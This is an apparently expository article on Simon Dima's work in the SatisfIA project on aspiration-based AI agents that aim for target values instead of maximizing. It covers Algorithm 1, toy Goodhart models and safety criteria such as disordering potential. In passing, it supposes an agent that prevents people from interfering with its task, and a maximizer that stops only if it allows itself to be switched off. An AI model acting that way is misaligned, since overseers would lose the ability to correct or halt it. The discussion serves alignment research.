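# Simon Dima's work on AI agents that aim for targets instead of maximizing

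## Simon Dima, the SatisfIA project and the case against maximizing

Simon Dima is a computer scientist from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris who has worked on AI agents that aim for a target instead of maximizing a score. The work is part of SatisfIA, a project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Dima co-wrote parts of "Aspiration-based designs" (2024), the project's sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, and wrote a paper with three co-authors that came out in August of the same year.

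The conventional way to give an AI agent a goal is with an objective function, a formula that scores states or histories of the world. A maximizer is an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected score and takes it. Without the search in this definition, every machine would count as a maximizer, because one can always find some function afterwards that its behaviour maximizes.

SatisfIA's agents instead get an aspiration, which is a goal stated as a constraint to meet, such as a target value or an acceptable range. Heitzig's (2023) call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, gives the example of an AI butler asked to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80 °C, in ten minutes at most, using no more than a dollar's worth of resources, with at least a 95% chance of success. The maximizing version of this order would be for as much tea as possible, as fast and as cheaply as possible.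 A policy is a rule that determines which action, or which random mix of actions, an agent takes in each situation. Many policies would satisfy the first order, whereas a maximizer has almost no choice because it must take whichever policy scores highest. The project hopes to use this freedom of choice to make agents safer.

### Dima's part in the work

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the project's method from one target to several at once. Dima is listed first because the order is alphabetical, and the four authors state that they contributed equally. According to their credit statement, Dima, Simon Fischer and Joss Oliver did formal analysis and writing, while Heitzig had the idea, supplied the method and the software, supervised, and did some of the writing. So the approach is Heitzig's, and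 Dima contributed mostly mathematics. That fits Dima's next step, a 2025 internship at the French computing institute Inria on extracting runnable code from proof assistants, which are programs for checking proofs. Dima's personal page offers several self-descriptions, including "a lost physicist happily wandering through type and category theory".

How Dima joined SatisfIA is less clear. The project took volunteers from AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which both place newcomers on research projects, and interns from the French écoles normales supérieures (ENS). SatisfIA lists Dima as a team member and a master's student at ENS. The 2024 paper's acknowledgements include AI Safety Camp and SPAR, but not who came through which. An ENS internship seems the more likely route, but Dima may have gone through the camp as well.

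Dima's name is certain on two of the sequence's five posts, the first and *Outlook*, so the views below are the project's, not Dima's in particular. Heitzig's profile lists four posts from 28 April 2024 and one from 15 July. Jacobs (2024) posted the first, *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, which also appears on the profiles of Dima, Fischer and Heitzig. Heitzig (2024) posted the second, *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, which is also on Fischer's profile. The third, on safety criteria, names only Heitzig. Heitzig, Oliver, Thomas Finn and Dima share the by-line of *Outlook*, a short post on harder environments. The July post also appears to be joint.

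### The first attempt, with learning agents

The project began in 2023, when Heitzig and an intern, Clément Dumas, tried to build agents that aim for targets using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Dima's name doesn't appear in the project until later. Heitzig and Dumas were thinking of tasks where the reward reflects what the user values so poorly that maximizing it would probably not serve the user. Dumas spent two months adapting Q-learning, a standard method. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

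Dumas's first idea was to aim partway. In each state the agent takes the lowest and the highest available estimate and mixes its actions so that the expected value lands at

lowest + λ · (highest − lowest),

where λ = 0 gives a minimizer and λ = 1 a maximizer. Another intern proved that the learning process settles down for every value of λ. This worked as hoped in "bandit" tasks, which amount to choosing among slot machines: the choice affects the payout and nothing else, so the average total rises in a straight line with λ. Once actions have lasting consequences the line bends. Take a task where the agent reaches a good state with probability λ and then collects 20λ there on average. The expected total is 20λ², and setting λ to one half yields 5, a quarter of the maximum. A user who wants half the maximum cannot tell in advance which λ to ask for. In simulated boat racing the relation did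 look quadratic.

So Dumas set the target directly and carried it forward from step to step. Simply subtracting what the agent has already received fails when an early reward overshoots the target. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step gives a reward of either 15 or 1, with equal chances. After the 1, the agent aims for 9 more and gets them. After the 15, it should aim for −5, but it can't reach that, so it ends with 15. The average is 12.5. Dumas therefore had the agent rescale its target at each step, so that the target always stays within what the agent can still reach and lucky and unlucky outcomes offset each other. In theory, this meets the target exactly on average.

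In practice the rescaling rule worked poorly. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the targets seemed hard to reach and the agents took the maximizing actions. As exploration decreased, they got stuck doing so. Dumas added a parameter to adjust between the crude subtraction rule and the rescaling rule, and found that good performance needed a setting close to the crude one. The explanation, which I think is the most useful result of the internship, is that rescaling needs three interdependent sets of estimates to be accurate at once, while ordinary Q-learning only needs to rank the actions correctly. A later version trained the upper and lower bounds separately, and after a million steps the rescaling rule matched the crude one in boat racing and repeated bandit tasks. It still did poorly in a simple grid world.

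Heitzig then switched from learning to planning, after discussions at a 2023 unconference and at FAR Labs and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A planning agent starts with a world model, which describes the states that can follow each action and their probabilities, so it can calculate the reachable totals instead of estimating them. The project reported that this "worked much better". The switch avoided the problem of 2023 but didn't solve it, since the totals are now assumed to be correct. By spring 2024, about a dozen people were each working on the planning version for a few hours a week.

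### Why a safe objective function may be out of reach

The *Informal introduction* starts from two concerns. The first, presented without argument, is that artificial general intelligence may be inevitable. The second is that there may be no objective function that is safe to maximize, and the project gives four reasons for it. First, there may be no moral truths on which everyone could agree, and so nothing for the function to express. Second, even if such truths exist, humanity has argued about them for a very long time and seems unlikely to settle them before the function is needed. Third, even if they were settled, someone would have to turn them into a formula that a machine can evaluate in reasonable time. Fourth, someone would have to verify that the system follows the formula, which could be hopeless if the formula is complicated enough.

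The argument needs only one of these objections to hold, but they are not equally strong. The first two concern a function that captures everything people value, and a function might be safe to maximize without doing that. For instance, it might score only a narrow task and penalize all other change, though whether anyone can write such a penalty is an old problem in the field. The argument seems to me to rest mainly on the third objection. The fourth applies to any goal, including aspirations, since someone must also verify that the agent stops at 150 ml of tea.

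The possibility that a safe function may be unobtainable also doesn't by itself show that an agent should aim for a target instead. SatisfIA supports that step with Goodhart's law, the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, the law counts against aspirations too, because an aspiration is a target. The project needs the weaker, more quantitative claim that the damage grows as an agent pushes the measure towards its extreme. This claim has to be tested empirically, or at least in models, and the toy models below address it.

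The project then assumes six working hypotheses, numbered III to VIII. Hypothesis III is that an agent must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world, though it may maximize a property of the policy itself, such as how random it is. Hypothesis IV is that the decision algorithm must be hard-coded. Hypothesis V is that research should deal with planning first and learning later. Hypothesis VI is that there are useful safety criteria, formulas that rate how risky an action looks without reference to particular human values, for example by how much change it could cause or how unusual it is. Hypothesis VII is that designers can and should give guarantees about what the agent will do. Hypothesis VIII is that an algorithm should work backwards from the end of the task one step at a time and never list the possible policies, because their number grows exponentially with the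 number of states.

The project offers these as premises to try out, and III in particular claims more than the preceding argument supports. Doubt about finding a safe function is a reason to be cautious about maximizing, but it doesn't show that maximizing is always unsafe. The rule also has a loophole, which the project acknowledges and leaves for later. An agent that never maximizes anything could still cause another agent to maximize.

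### A hard-coded decision rule, and today's systems

Hypothesis IV fits current AI least well. It bans decision rules that emerge from training, so that the rule by which the agent picks actions is known in advance and open to proof. It expressly excludes designs in which a single transformer or other large neural network represents the policy. The leading AI agents of late 2026 are roughly of this kind. Ordinary code passes documents to the network and runs the commands it issues, but the trained network chooses those commands. In 2024 the project conceded that systems built on language models were not modular in the way it assumes, but pointed out that some prominent researchers were calling for modular designs. The field has not moved toward such designs since.

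A trained network does not necessarily do the maximizing that hypothesis IV is meant to prevent. Training a model to earn reward does not make it an agent that searches for the highest reward, since training uses limited data, stops short of the optimum, and can produce any number of habits that happened to score well. Such a network may not be a maximizer by the project's own definition, but nobody can tell by inspecting it what kind of agent it is instead. The hypothesis therefore makes more sense as a requirement of verifiability than as a ban on maximizing, and the proofs that follow from it do not apply to the agents people actually use. People can give a language model an aspiration in plain words, but nothing in its construction guarantees that it will meet the aspiration, or how.

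Dima and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which a fixed decision rule uses learned values. Reinforcement learning could approximate the quantities that their planning algorithm needs, and early experiments with a single target looked encouraging. The guarantee would then be only as good as the learned values. The 2023 agents failed because their values weren't accurate enough, so I would want to see this approach learn accurate values in something harder than a boat race before relying on it.

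Another objection is that the danger doesn't come from maximizing. An agent told to make a few trillion paperclips and no more may still find that people don't want it to make them, and that the surest way to reach its target is to stop those people from being able to interfere. Heitzig accepts this. He thinks aspirations may be necessary for safety but are certainly not sufficient, and that a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps by submitting its plans to a human jury.

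### Two toy models

In July 2024 the project published two small models that test the premise about extremes. In one, an agent does the shopping for a household. Each good j has a value c_j to the household, the agent spends a share f_j of the budget on it, and the household's utility is

u = Σ c_j · log f_j,

leaving out a term for prices and budget that is the same for every choice. The best plan is to spend in proportion to value. An agent with wrong estimates of the values spends in proportion to those instead, and the household loses

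L = C · D(true shares ‖ estimated shares),

where C is the sum of the true values and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Suppose two goods, A and B, have true values 3 and 6, so the household should spend a third of its money on A and two thirds on B. If the agent estimates the values as 0.2 and 1.2, it spends one seventh on A and six sevenths on B, since only the ratio of the estimates matters. The loss is 3·ln(7/3) + 6·ln(7/9), or about 2.54 − 1.51 = 1.03, which is equivalent to spending an 11% smaller budget perfectly. If the agent almost ignores A and gives it a thousandth of the budget, the loss rises to 15, equivalent to losing about 81% of the budget. The loss grows without limit as A's share goes to zero. The example quantifies the familiar worry about an objective function that leaves something out.

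A loss of this kind is not by itself an argument against maximizing, because bad estimates hurt any agent that relies on them, and taking the option that looks best might still be the best anyone can do. The Goodhart effect is the more specific finding that, past some point, options that score higher on the estimate are actually worse. To look for it, the project drew many sets of true values, perturbed each set with random errors, and ranked 1,000 random budgets by both true and estimated utility. With the error parameter σ at 1, there was no Goodhart effect. Average true utility rose all the way up the estimated ranking, from about −50 for the budget 200th from the bottom to about −37 for the top one, so the agent did best by choosing the top-ranked budget. With σ at 3, average true utility rose until about the 950th budget from the bottom, then fell sharply within the top 50. An agent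 that always took the budget at the 95th percentile would have done better than the maximizer.

The errors are multiplicative, and σ is their standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. At σ = 1 a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.7, and at σ = 3 by a factor of about 20. The maximizer therefore did better under errors that most people would call serious, and did worse only when the estimates were close to worthless. The Goodhart effect was also stronger with fewer goods and with goods of similar value. These results assume that the agent takes its estimates at face value. The project's understanding is that an agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were, and corrected for it, would show no Goodhart effect, though the effect could return if the agent misjudged its own unreliability. One could fairly conclude from the shopping model that agents should discount their estimates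 and keep maximizing.

The other model is closer to the way developers train AI systems on human preferences. A complicated polynomial in five quantities, each between −1 and 1, describes how much a person values a state. The person ranks 20 example states, with slight errors, and the agent fits the simplest polynomial that agrees with the ranking. The project ran this 100 times, and each time the agent picked the state it rated highest out of 1,000 new ones. In about a quarter of the runs, that state was among the worst 200 in the person's true ranking.

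The project describes this as worse than random, since a state picked blindly would land in the worst fifth only 20% of the time. A hundred runs are too few to support that, because 25 or more such runs would occur about one time in eight even if the true rate were 20%. The results better support the conclusion that the agent had learned something, since its favourite was also among the best 100 states in about a quarter of the runs. Chance would give a tenth, and the difference is too big to be luck. The agent's top choice was often excellent and often terrible, and it was no more likely than a randomly picked state to fall in the better half. The poor fit is not surprising, because the agent had only 20 ranked examples for fitting a polynomial with 1,024 coefficients.

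*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper by Neth from outside the project, gives a more general account of when maximizing does harm than the project does. Neth models an objective function that covers only some of the features people care about. If every feature takes resources to provide, a maximizer will drive all the omitted ones down to their lowest possible level, because the resources they use could raise its score instead. Whether that leaves people worse off depends on where they began. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the agent maximizes x alone, which takes it to about (4.25, 0) with a true value of 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but a slight gain from (2, 2), worth 4. Roughly, Neth's condition for harm is that some omitted feature matters so much that no feasible world without it is as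 good as the present one.

vojtakovarik, in *vojtakovarik's shortform*, a LessWrong post, objects that the result depends on the assumption about costs, and that this assumption almost never holds. If cutting back an omitted feature frees no resources, a maximizer has no reason to cut it. The objection seems right about how far the theorem reaches, though scarce money, land and time do make for plenty of cases where the assumption is near enough true. Neth, for what it is worth, does not turn to aspirations as the remedy. One of the responses Neth considers is to go on maximizing the imperfect measure until things visibly get worse and then stop, which for an AI system depends on its letting itself be switched off.

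## How an agent can meet a target value on average

The second post of "Aspiration-based designs" gives a rule for choosing an action at each step based on a target for the whole task. Heitzig starts from a general-purpose AI system that receives one task after another without knowing the later ones. For each task, the system builds a small world model that covers only what matters until the next task arrives or someone switches the system off. The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of actions with uncertain results. It has a finite set of states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The task ends when it reaches a terminal state.

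A conventional model of this kind also contains a reward for each step. Heitzig replaces the reward with an evaluation metric, a quantity that is relevant to the task but for which higher is not necessarily better, such as global mean temperature, a client's body mass or the position of the agent's right thumb. Each step changes the metric by an amount called the Delta, and the Total is the sum of the Deltas over the whole task. Deltas add up just as rewards do, but the agent has to make the expected Total equal a given number e rather than maximize it. The expected Total is the average of all possible Totals, weighted by their probabilities, so any single attempt may miss e.

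Heitzig's running example is a butler that buys apples. The household eats 21 a week and likes to keep about five in reserve, so with x apples in stock it asks for 26 − x. Missing the target in one week does little harm, because a shortfall lowers x, which raises the next order. A guarantee about averages is much more useful for a repeated errand like this one than for a task that happens once.

The same framework can express a chance of success. If an acceptable final state counts as 1 and any other state as 0, the expected Total is the probability of success. An agent told to succeed with probability exactly 0.95 must then fail one time in twenty, even if it could succeed every time. The project later removed this problem by allowing a range of acceptable values.

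### Working out what is reachable

Before acting, the agent works out the highest and lowest expected Totals it could still achieve from every state. It does this backwards from the end of the task. In a terminal state nothing more can happen, so both values are zero. For earlier states the highest values follow from the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can come after it:

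Q⁺(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V⁺(s′)]

V⁺(s) = the largest Q⁺(s, a) over all actions a

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and δ(s, a, s′) is the expected Delta for that step. Q⁺(s, a) is the highest average the agent can get if it takes action a now and maximizes from then on. The lowest values, Q⁻ and V⁻, come from the same equations with "smallest" in place of "largest". The feasibility interval of a state runs from V⁻(s) to V⁺(s), and that of an action from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a).

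In the apple example, the agent starts at home and can walk to the market, take the bus or stay in. Walking always gets it there. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The intervals are worked out backwards, starting with the market, where the interval is 3 to 6. Walking has the same interval because it always leads to the market. Taking the bus multiplies both ends by 2/3, which gives 2 to 4, and staying in gives only 0. The interval at the start is therefore 0 to 6.

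Dima and colleagues report that the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. That number can be very large, partly because each state also records the time. Recording the time guarantees that the agent never returns to an earlier state, which is required for the proof below.

### The simplest guarantee, and an ice age

If the world model is correct, the agent can meet a target exactly when the target lies in the feasibility interval of the starting state s₀. One half of this lemma is immediate, because no policy can average more than the maximizing policy or less than the minimizing one. For the other half, take the target's relative position in the interval:

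p = (e − V⁻(s₀)) / (V⁺(s₀) − V⁻(s₀))

The agent follows the maximizing policy for the whole task with probability p, and otherwise it follows the minimizing policy. The average is then p · V⁺(s₀) + (1 − p) · V⁻(s₀), which equals e. With a target of 2.5 apples, p is 5/12, so the agent would have a 5/12 chance of walking to the market and buying six apples, and would otherwise stay at home.

The proof is valid, but its procedure would be a terrible way to run an agent. Heitzig's example is an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, with global mean temperature as its metric. The procedure could have the agent choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature across the two outcomes matches the target. Meeting a target on average therefore doesn't make an agent safe, even when the target is sensible.

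Another simple method is to toss a coin with a fixed weight at every step to choose between the action with the highest Q⁺ and the one with the lowest Q⁻. Some weight must give the right average, because the expected Total changes continuously from V⁻(s₀) to V⁺(s₀) as the weight goes from 0 to 1. Heitzig objects that it is unclear how to compute that weight in practice. This seems too pessimistic for a finite model, since one backward pass gives the expected Total for any trial weight, so bisection would close in on the right one. Heitzig's stronger objection is that the agent would still take an extreme action at every step.

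### Algorithm 1

Heitzig's own method, Algorithm 1, gives the agent a target and updates it during the task. In a state s with target e, the agent does the following.

1. For each action, it sets an action target by clipping e to the action's feasibility interval. If e lies inside the interval, the action target is e itself. Otherwise it is the nearer end of the interval.
2. It picks an under-achieving action a₋, with an action target e₋ no higher than e, and an over-achieving action a₊, with an action target e₊ no lower than e.
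3. It calculates p = (e − e₋) / (e₊ − e₋). If both action targets equal e, any probability will do, and the convention is one half.
4. It takes a₊ with probability p and a₋ otherwise, and observes the new state s′.
5. It finds the relative position λ of the chosen action's target within that action's interval, and sets the new target at the same relative position in the interval of the new state, V⁻(s′) + λ · (V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)).

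Suitable actions for step 2 always exist if e is feasible. The maximizing policy's first action can reach at least e, so clipping never puts its target below e. By the same reasoning, clipping never puts the target of the minimizing policy's first action above e.

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The interval for walking starts at 3, so the action target for walking is 3. The interval for the bus contains 2.5, so its action target is 2.5, and the action target for staying in is 0. If the agent chooses between staying in and walking, it walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6. When it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3, the bottom of the interval there, so it buys one pack. The average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

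If the agent picks staying in and the bus instead, p is 1, so it takes the bus for certain. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. At the market, the agent buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise, which averages 3.75. If the bus is late, the new target is 0, the only value still possible. The overall average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

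The agent has to remember its target for this to work. It can be in the same market with a target of 3 or 3.75, depending on how it got there, and it will shop differently in each case.

The intervals for walking and for the bus both contain a target of 3.5. If the agent picks those two actions, it can toss a coin to choose between them. Walking leaves the target at 3.5, while a successful bus ride raises it to 5.25, and two thirds of 5.25 is 3.5.

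All the methods so far meet a target of 2.5, but they produce quite different shopping trips:

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.0 |
| Weighted coin between extreme actions at each step | 46% | 25% | 29% | 2.6 |
| Algorithm 1, taking the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Algorithm 1, walking or staying in | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |

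With either pair, Algorithm 1 does better here than the two simple methods. The bus gives more varied results than walking or staying in because it is unreliable, even though its action target equals the target exactly.

The algorithm leaves the choice of pair open, and the guarantee holds even for a bad pair. In the climate example, an action that makes an ice age unavoidable would under-achieve, and one that makes a runaway greenhouse effect unavoidable would over-achieve. Step 2 allows the agent to pick these two actions. Any safety has to come from how the agent chooses the pair, and the project proposes separate criteria for that choice.

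In a comment below the post, a reader summarized the idea as randomly combining policies whose expected values lie above and below the target, drawn from some "mostly safe" distribution. The reader said that the policies closest to the target might involve optimizing for exactly that number, when people want something reasonable that gets near it. Heitzig replied "Exactly!" Precision in the average is therefore less important to the design than it seems. The mixing in steps 3 and 4 lets the agent choose its actions on other grounds and still reach the right average.

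### Why the average comes out right

The proof that Algorithm 1 works shows that an agent in state s with a feasible target e will average e from there on, and that an agent that has just chosen action a, with action target eₐ, will average eₐ. Heitzig proves both claims by backward induction, showing that they hold at the end of the task and that they hold at each earlier step if they hold at all later ones.

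In a terminal state, the only feasible target is 0, and the agent gets 0. For any earlier state, suppose the second claim holds for the available actions. Then the agent gets (1 − p) · e₋ + p · e₊ on average, which equals e by the choice of p in step 3.

For the second claim, suppose the first holds for every state that could follow. The agent will then average

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V⁻(s′) + λ · (V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′))].

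Since λ is the same for every s′, it can come out of the sum. By the Bellman equations, the sum then equals Q⁻(s, a) + λ · (Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)). This is eₐ, because step 5 defined λ as the relative position of eₐ in the action's interval. The targets stay feasible throughout because clipping and rescaling both put them inside the relevant interval.

The proof needs the model to be finite and free of loops, so that the induction has an end to start from and no state's value depends on itself. Heitzig expects the idea to carry over to loops and endless tasks, with some extra work to make sure that the averages exist. The other condition, a correct model, is harder to relax. The Bellman equations use the model's probabilities, so they give the real average only if those probabilities are right. If the bus really has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the agent that takes it will average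 1.875 apples but still calculate 2.5. The agent that walks or stays in is unaffected. The effect of a modelling error therefore depends on the chosen actions, and the theorem gives no bound on it.

### How the algorithm handles luck

Step 5 never subtracts what the agent has just received. The Delta affects the new target only through the action's interval, which includes it, while the new state's interval doesn't. This avoids the overshooting problem of 2023, in which the target was 10 and the first step gave 15 or 1 with equal chances. Suppose the agent can add anything from 0 to 9 afterwards. The interval before the first step is then 8 to 17, and a target of 10 lies 2/9 of the way along it. After either result, the new target is 2/9 of the way from 0 to 9, which is 2. The Totals are therefore 17 and 3, which average 10.

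That is correct, but a sensible person would hardly do it. After the 15, the agent adds another 2 although it is already over the target, and after the 1, it adds only 2 when it could add 9. It could instead aim for 0 more after the 15 and 4 more after the 1, which gives Totals of 15 and 5 with the same average and less spread. The more general scheme that Dima and colleagues set out later in 2024 allows this, because it only requires that every new target be feasible and that the new targets plus the Deltas average out to the old target. Rescaling is simpler, because the agent can wait to see which state it reaches and calculate a target for that state alone.

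### Clipping and its alternatives

Heitzig acknowledges a weakness in step 1. When the agent clips a target to the end of an interval and takes that action, it behaves as a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. This happens whenever one action target is strictly above the current target and the other is strictly below it, because both must then have been clipped. The agent minimizes after the over-achieving action and maximizes after the under-achieving one. This is harmless in the apple example, where minimizing at the market means buying one pack. It would be more worrying in an agent that put off a big job until the target was out of reach, because it would then do as much as it could in the time left.

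An alternative is to rescale in step 1 too, so that a target halfway up the state's interval becomes a target halfway up each action's interval. This keeps the agent away from the ends of the intervals but makes the results less predictable. Suppose the agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. On the first day, the state's interval is 0 to 2, and the actions' intervals are 0 to 1 for buying nothing and 1 to 2 for buying an apple. Rescaling gives the two actions targets of 0.5 and 1.5, so the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. Either way, its target for the second day is half an apple, so it tosses a coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With clipping, both actions keep the target of 1, and the agent buys an apple on exactly one of the two days.

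The problem gets worse over longer periods. With a hundred days and a target of 50, the rescaling agent tosses a fair coin every day, which gives a standard deviation of five apples, while the clipping agent always gets 50. In this task, rescaling is also equivalent to the weighted coin that Heitzig had rejected, which chooses between the two extreme actions with the same odds every day. Heitzig therefore keeps clipping, and adds that any replacement should set each action's target separately, since comparing all pairs or mixtures of actions would take too much computing time.

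Another remedy is to narrow the intervals by setting their ends with two more moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. Dima and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds as long as the starting target lies between the averages of the two reference policies. For the apples, one reference policy could be to take the bus and buy one pack, which averages 2, and the other to walk and buy one pack, which gives 3. The agent can still meet a target of 2.5 and will never buy six apples, but it can no longer meet a target of 5. Someone also has to know which policies are moderate, which is easy enough for apples but is a large part of the original problem for the climate.

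## How the agent chooses among ways of meeting its target

Algorithm 1 meets the target on average whichever pair of actions the agent picks, so designers can use other criteria to choose the pair. In the third post of the sequence, Heitzig argues for using safety. Because the target is a constraint that many policies satisfy, the agent can look for a safe one among them without giving up its goal. Designers of maximizers use similar safety measures, but as penalties in the objective function, where a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them.

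The apple-buying butler example shows how much choice a target leaves the agent. Leaving memory aside, the butler's policy is described by its probabilities of walking, taking the bus, and buying two packs at the market, so each policy is a point in a three-dimensional solid. Only one point, where the butler always walks and always buys two packs, gives the maximum of six apples. The policies that average 2.5 apples form a surface, which has no volume. If the household accepts any average from 2 to 3, the acceptable policies fill about 35% of the solid. Heitzig extends the argument to any number of dimensions, where an exact target typically removes one dimension and a range of targets removes none.

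Having many policies to choose from helps only if some of them are safe and the agent can tell which.

### Criteria that look one step ahead

Heitzig's first criterion concerns the quality of the result more than safety. A household that wants 2.5 apples on average would rather not get none one week and six the next. The agent can therefore prefer actions whose action target eₐ is close to the current target e, using the score

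(eₐ − e)² / (V⁺(s) − V⁻(s))²,

where lower is better. If the agent mixes two actions, the variance of the Total is at least (1 − p)(e₋ − e)² + p(e₊ − e)², and keeping both action targets near e lowers this minimum. The variance itself can still be high. The score ignores the risk that the bus is late, so with a target of 2.5 the bus gets a perfect 0, although it gives more varied results than walking or staying in.

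Dima and colleagues give the full calculation. For a single metric, the agent works out the average squared Total from each action backwards,

M(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ² + 2δ · V(s′) + M(s′)],

and subtracts the square of the average Total. Here δ is the Delta of the step, and V(s′) and M(s′) are averages under the agent's own later choices. The agent must therefore work out how it will behave later before it can score its first action.

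Heitzig's toy safety criteria are meant to steer the agent away from extreme actions. In the example, an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Both criteria use the score 4 · (λ − 1/2)², where λ is a position within a range, so the score is 0 in the middle and 1 at either end. One criterion uses the position of the action target within the action's feasibility interval, and the other uses the position of the day's Delta between the smallest and largest Deltas available.

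| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of the action target | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two, as Heitzig calculates it | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |
| Sum of the two, with the scaling in the formulas | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

Under the first criterion, the agent harvests as much as it can, because a big harvest moves the middle of the action's interval closer to 14. Under the second, it does nothing for four days, because doing nothing is halfway between eating six apples and harvesting six. It then has to rush. Heitzig attributes both behaviors to the fact that neither score takes later actions into account.

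Heitzig also adds the two scores together and finds that the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, but that calculation uses raw distances in apples and leaves out the scaling in both formulas. With the scaling, the score for harvesting *a* apples on the first day is (14 − *a*)²/1296 + *a*²/36, which is lowest at *a* = 0, and the agent never harvests more than five in a day. So a one-step criterion can produce moderate behaviour, but in this example the result depends entirely on how heavily the designer weights each part, and two formulas based on nearly the same idea led to opposite extremes.

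### Accepting a range of averages

Heitzig thinks that special policies may be dangerous, and even a policy that meets an exact average is rather special, so the third post replaces the target value with an aspiration interval. For each action, the agent shifts this interval as little as possible to fit inside the action's feasibility interval, and shrinks it if it is too wide. It then picks one action whose resulting interval has a midpoint at or below that of the original interval and one whose midpoint is at or above it, and mixes them so that their midpoints average to the original midpoint. Finally, it rescales both ends of the interval to the new state, as Algorithm 1 does with a single value.

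Suppose the household accepts an average of 2 to 3 apples. The interval for walking becomes 3 to 4, and the interval for staying in is just 0. Their midpoints are 3.5 and 0, and the midpoint of the accepted range is 2.5, so the agent walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The combined interval is then 5/7 of 3 to 4, or about 2.1 to 2.9, which lies inside the accepted range. Heitzig proves that this method always keeps the average within the accepted range if the model is correct and the range is feasible. The proof relies on the rule that no action's interval may be wider than the current range.

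However, the agent doesn't use the leeway. The mixing and the rescaling both preserve midpoints, so its expected Total is always exactly the middle of the range. An agent that must succeed between 95% and 100% of the time would aim for 97.5%, and would fail one time in forty even when it could always succeed. The range does change the clipping. With a range, an agent that walks arrives at the market with a midpoint of 3.5 instead of a target of 3, so it isn't forced to minimize afterwards. The later algorithm of Dima and colleagues does use the leeway, by giving as much probability as possible to an action the agent has chosen freely.

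### Disordering potential

In the 2024 paper, Dima and colleagues give two safety criteria that cover more than the next step. One of them, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. They relate it to fail-safety and, more loosely, to power-seeking. They define it as the highest Shannon entropy that any policy could give to the future history of the world. Shannon entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, equal to log n for n equally likely possibilities.

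The agent calculates it backwards from the end of the task, where it is zero:

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a), summed over all actions a

The first equation adds the entropy of the next state to the entropy that can follow it. The second comes from finding the mix of actions with the highest total entropy. If the agent takes action a with probability pₐ, the total entropy is Σ pₐ · (H(s, a) − log pₐ). At the maximum, H(s, a) − log pₐ must be the same for every action, so pₐ is proportional to exp H(s, a). Substituting this back gives log Σ exp H(s, a).

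In a deterministic world, every action has one certain result, so exp H(s) is the number of histories that can follow state s. A state with 8 possible histories, for example, scores log 8. The butler's world is not deterministic, but its scores are also logs of whole numbers. Staying in has one possible history and scores log 1 = 0. Walking scores log 2 because it leads to a choice between one and two packs. The bus scores log 3 because a butler acting as unpredictably as possible could make three outcomes equally likely: no apples, three apples and six apples.

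The recursion doesn't quite match the definition because it counts sequences of actions as well as states, so two buttons with the same effect count as two histories. More seriously, the number of possible futures is a poor guide to whether those futures are good. If the butler burned down the market, it would have nothing left to disorder, and that action would score as well as staying at home. The criterion is suited to preventing an agent from gaining too much influence over the world, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible action.

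### Staying close to a default policy

The other criterion could catch some of those cases. It requires a default policy π⁰, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks, and it measures how far the agent departs from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the rest of the task:

K(s, a) = log(p̂ / π⁰(a | s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · K(s′)

K(s′) is the average divergence from state s′ onward, given how the agent will behave. The agent is still choosing, so it doesn't yet know how likely it is to take action a and uses an estimate p̂ instead. Dima and colleagues suggest setting p̂ to 1/(2 + d), where d is the number of evaluation metrics, which gives one third for a single metric.

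If people take an action half the time, its first term is log(0.333/0.5) ≈ −0.4. If they take it one time in a hundred, the term is about 3.5, and if they never take it, the score is infinite. People sent out for apples almost never burn down the market, so a butler with this criterion would be very unlikely to do it. This protection is only as good as the record of human behaviour, so it is weakest in new situations, where there may be nothing to imitate. The criterion also penalizes a new and better method as much as a dangerous one.

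### Why the agent should not simply minimize risk

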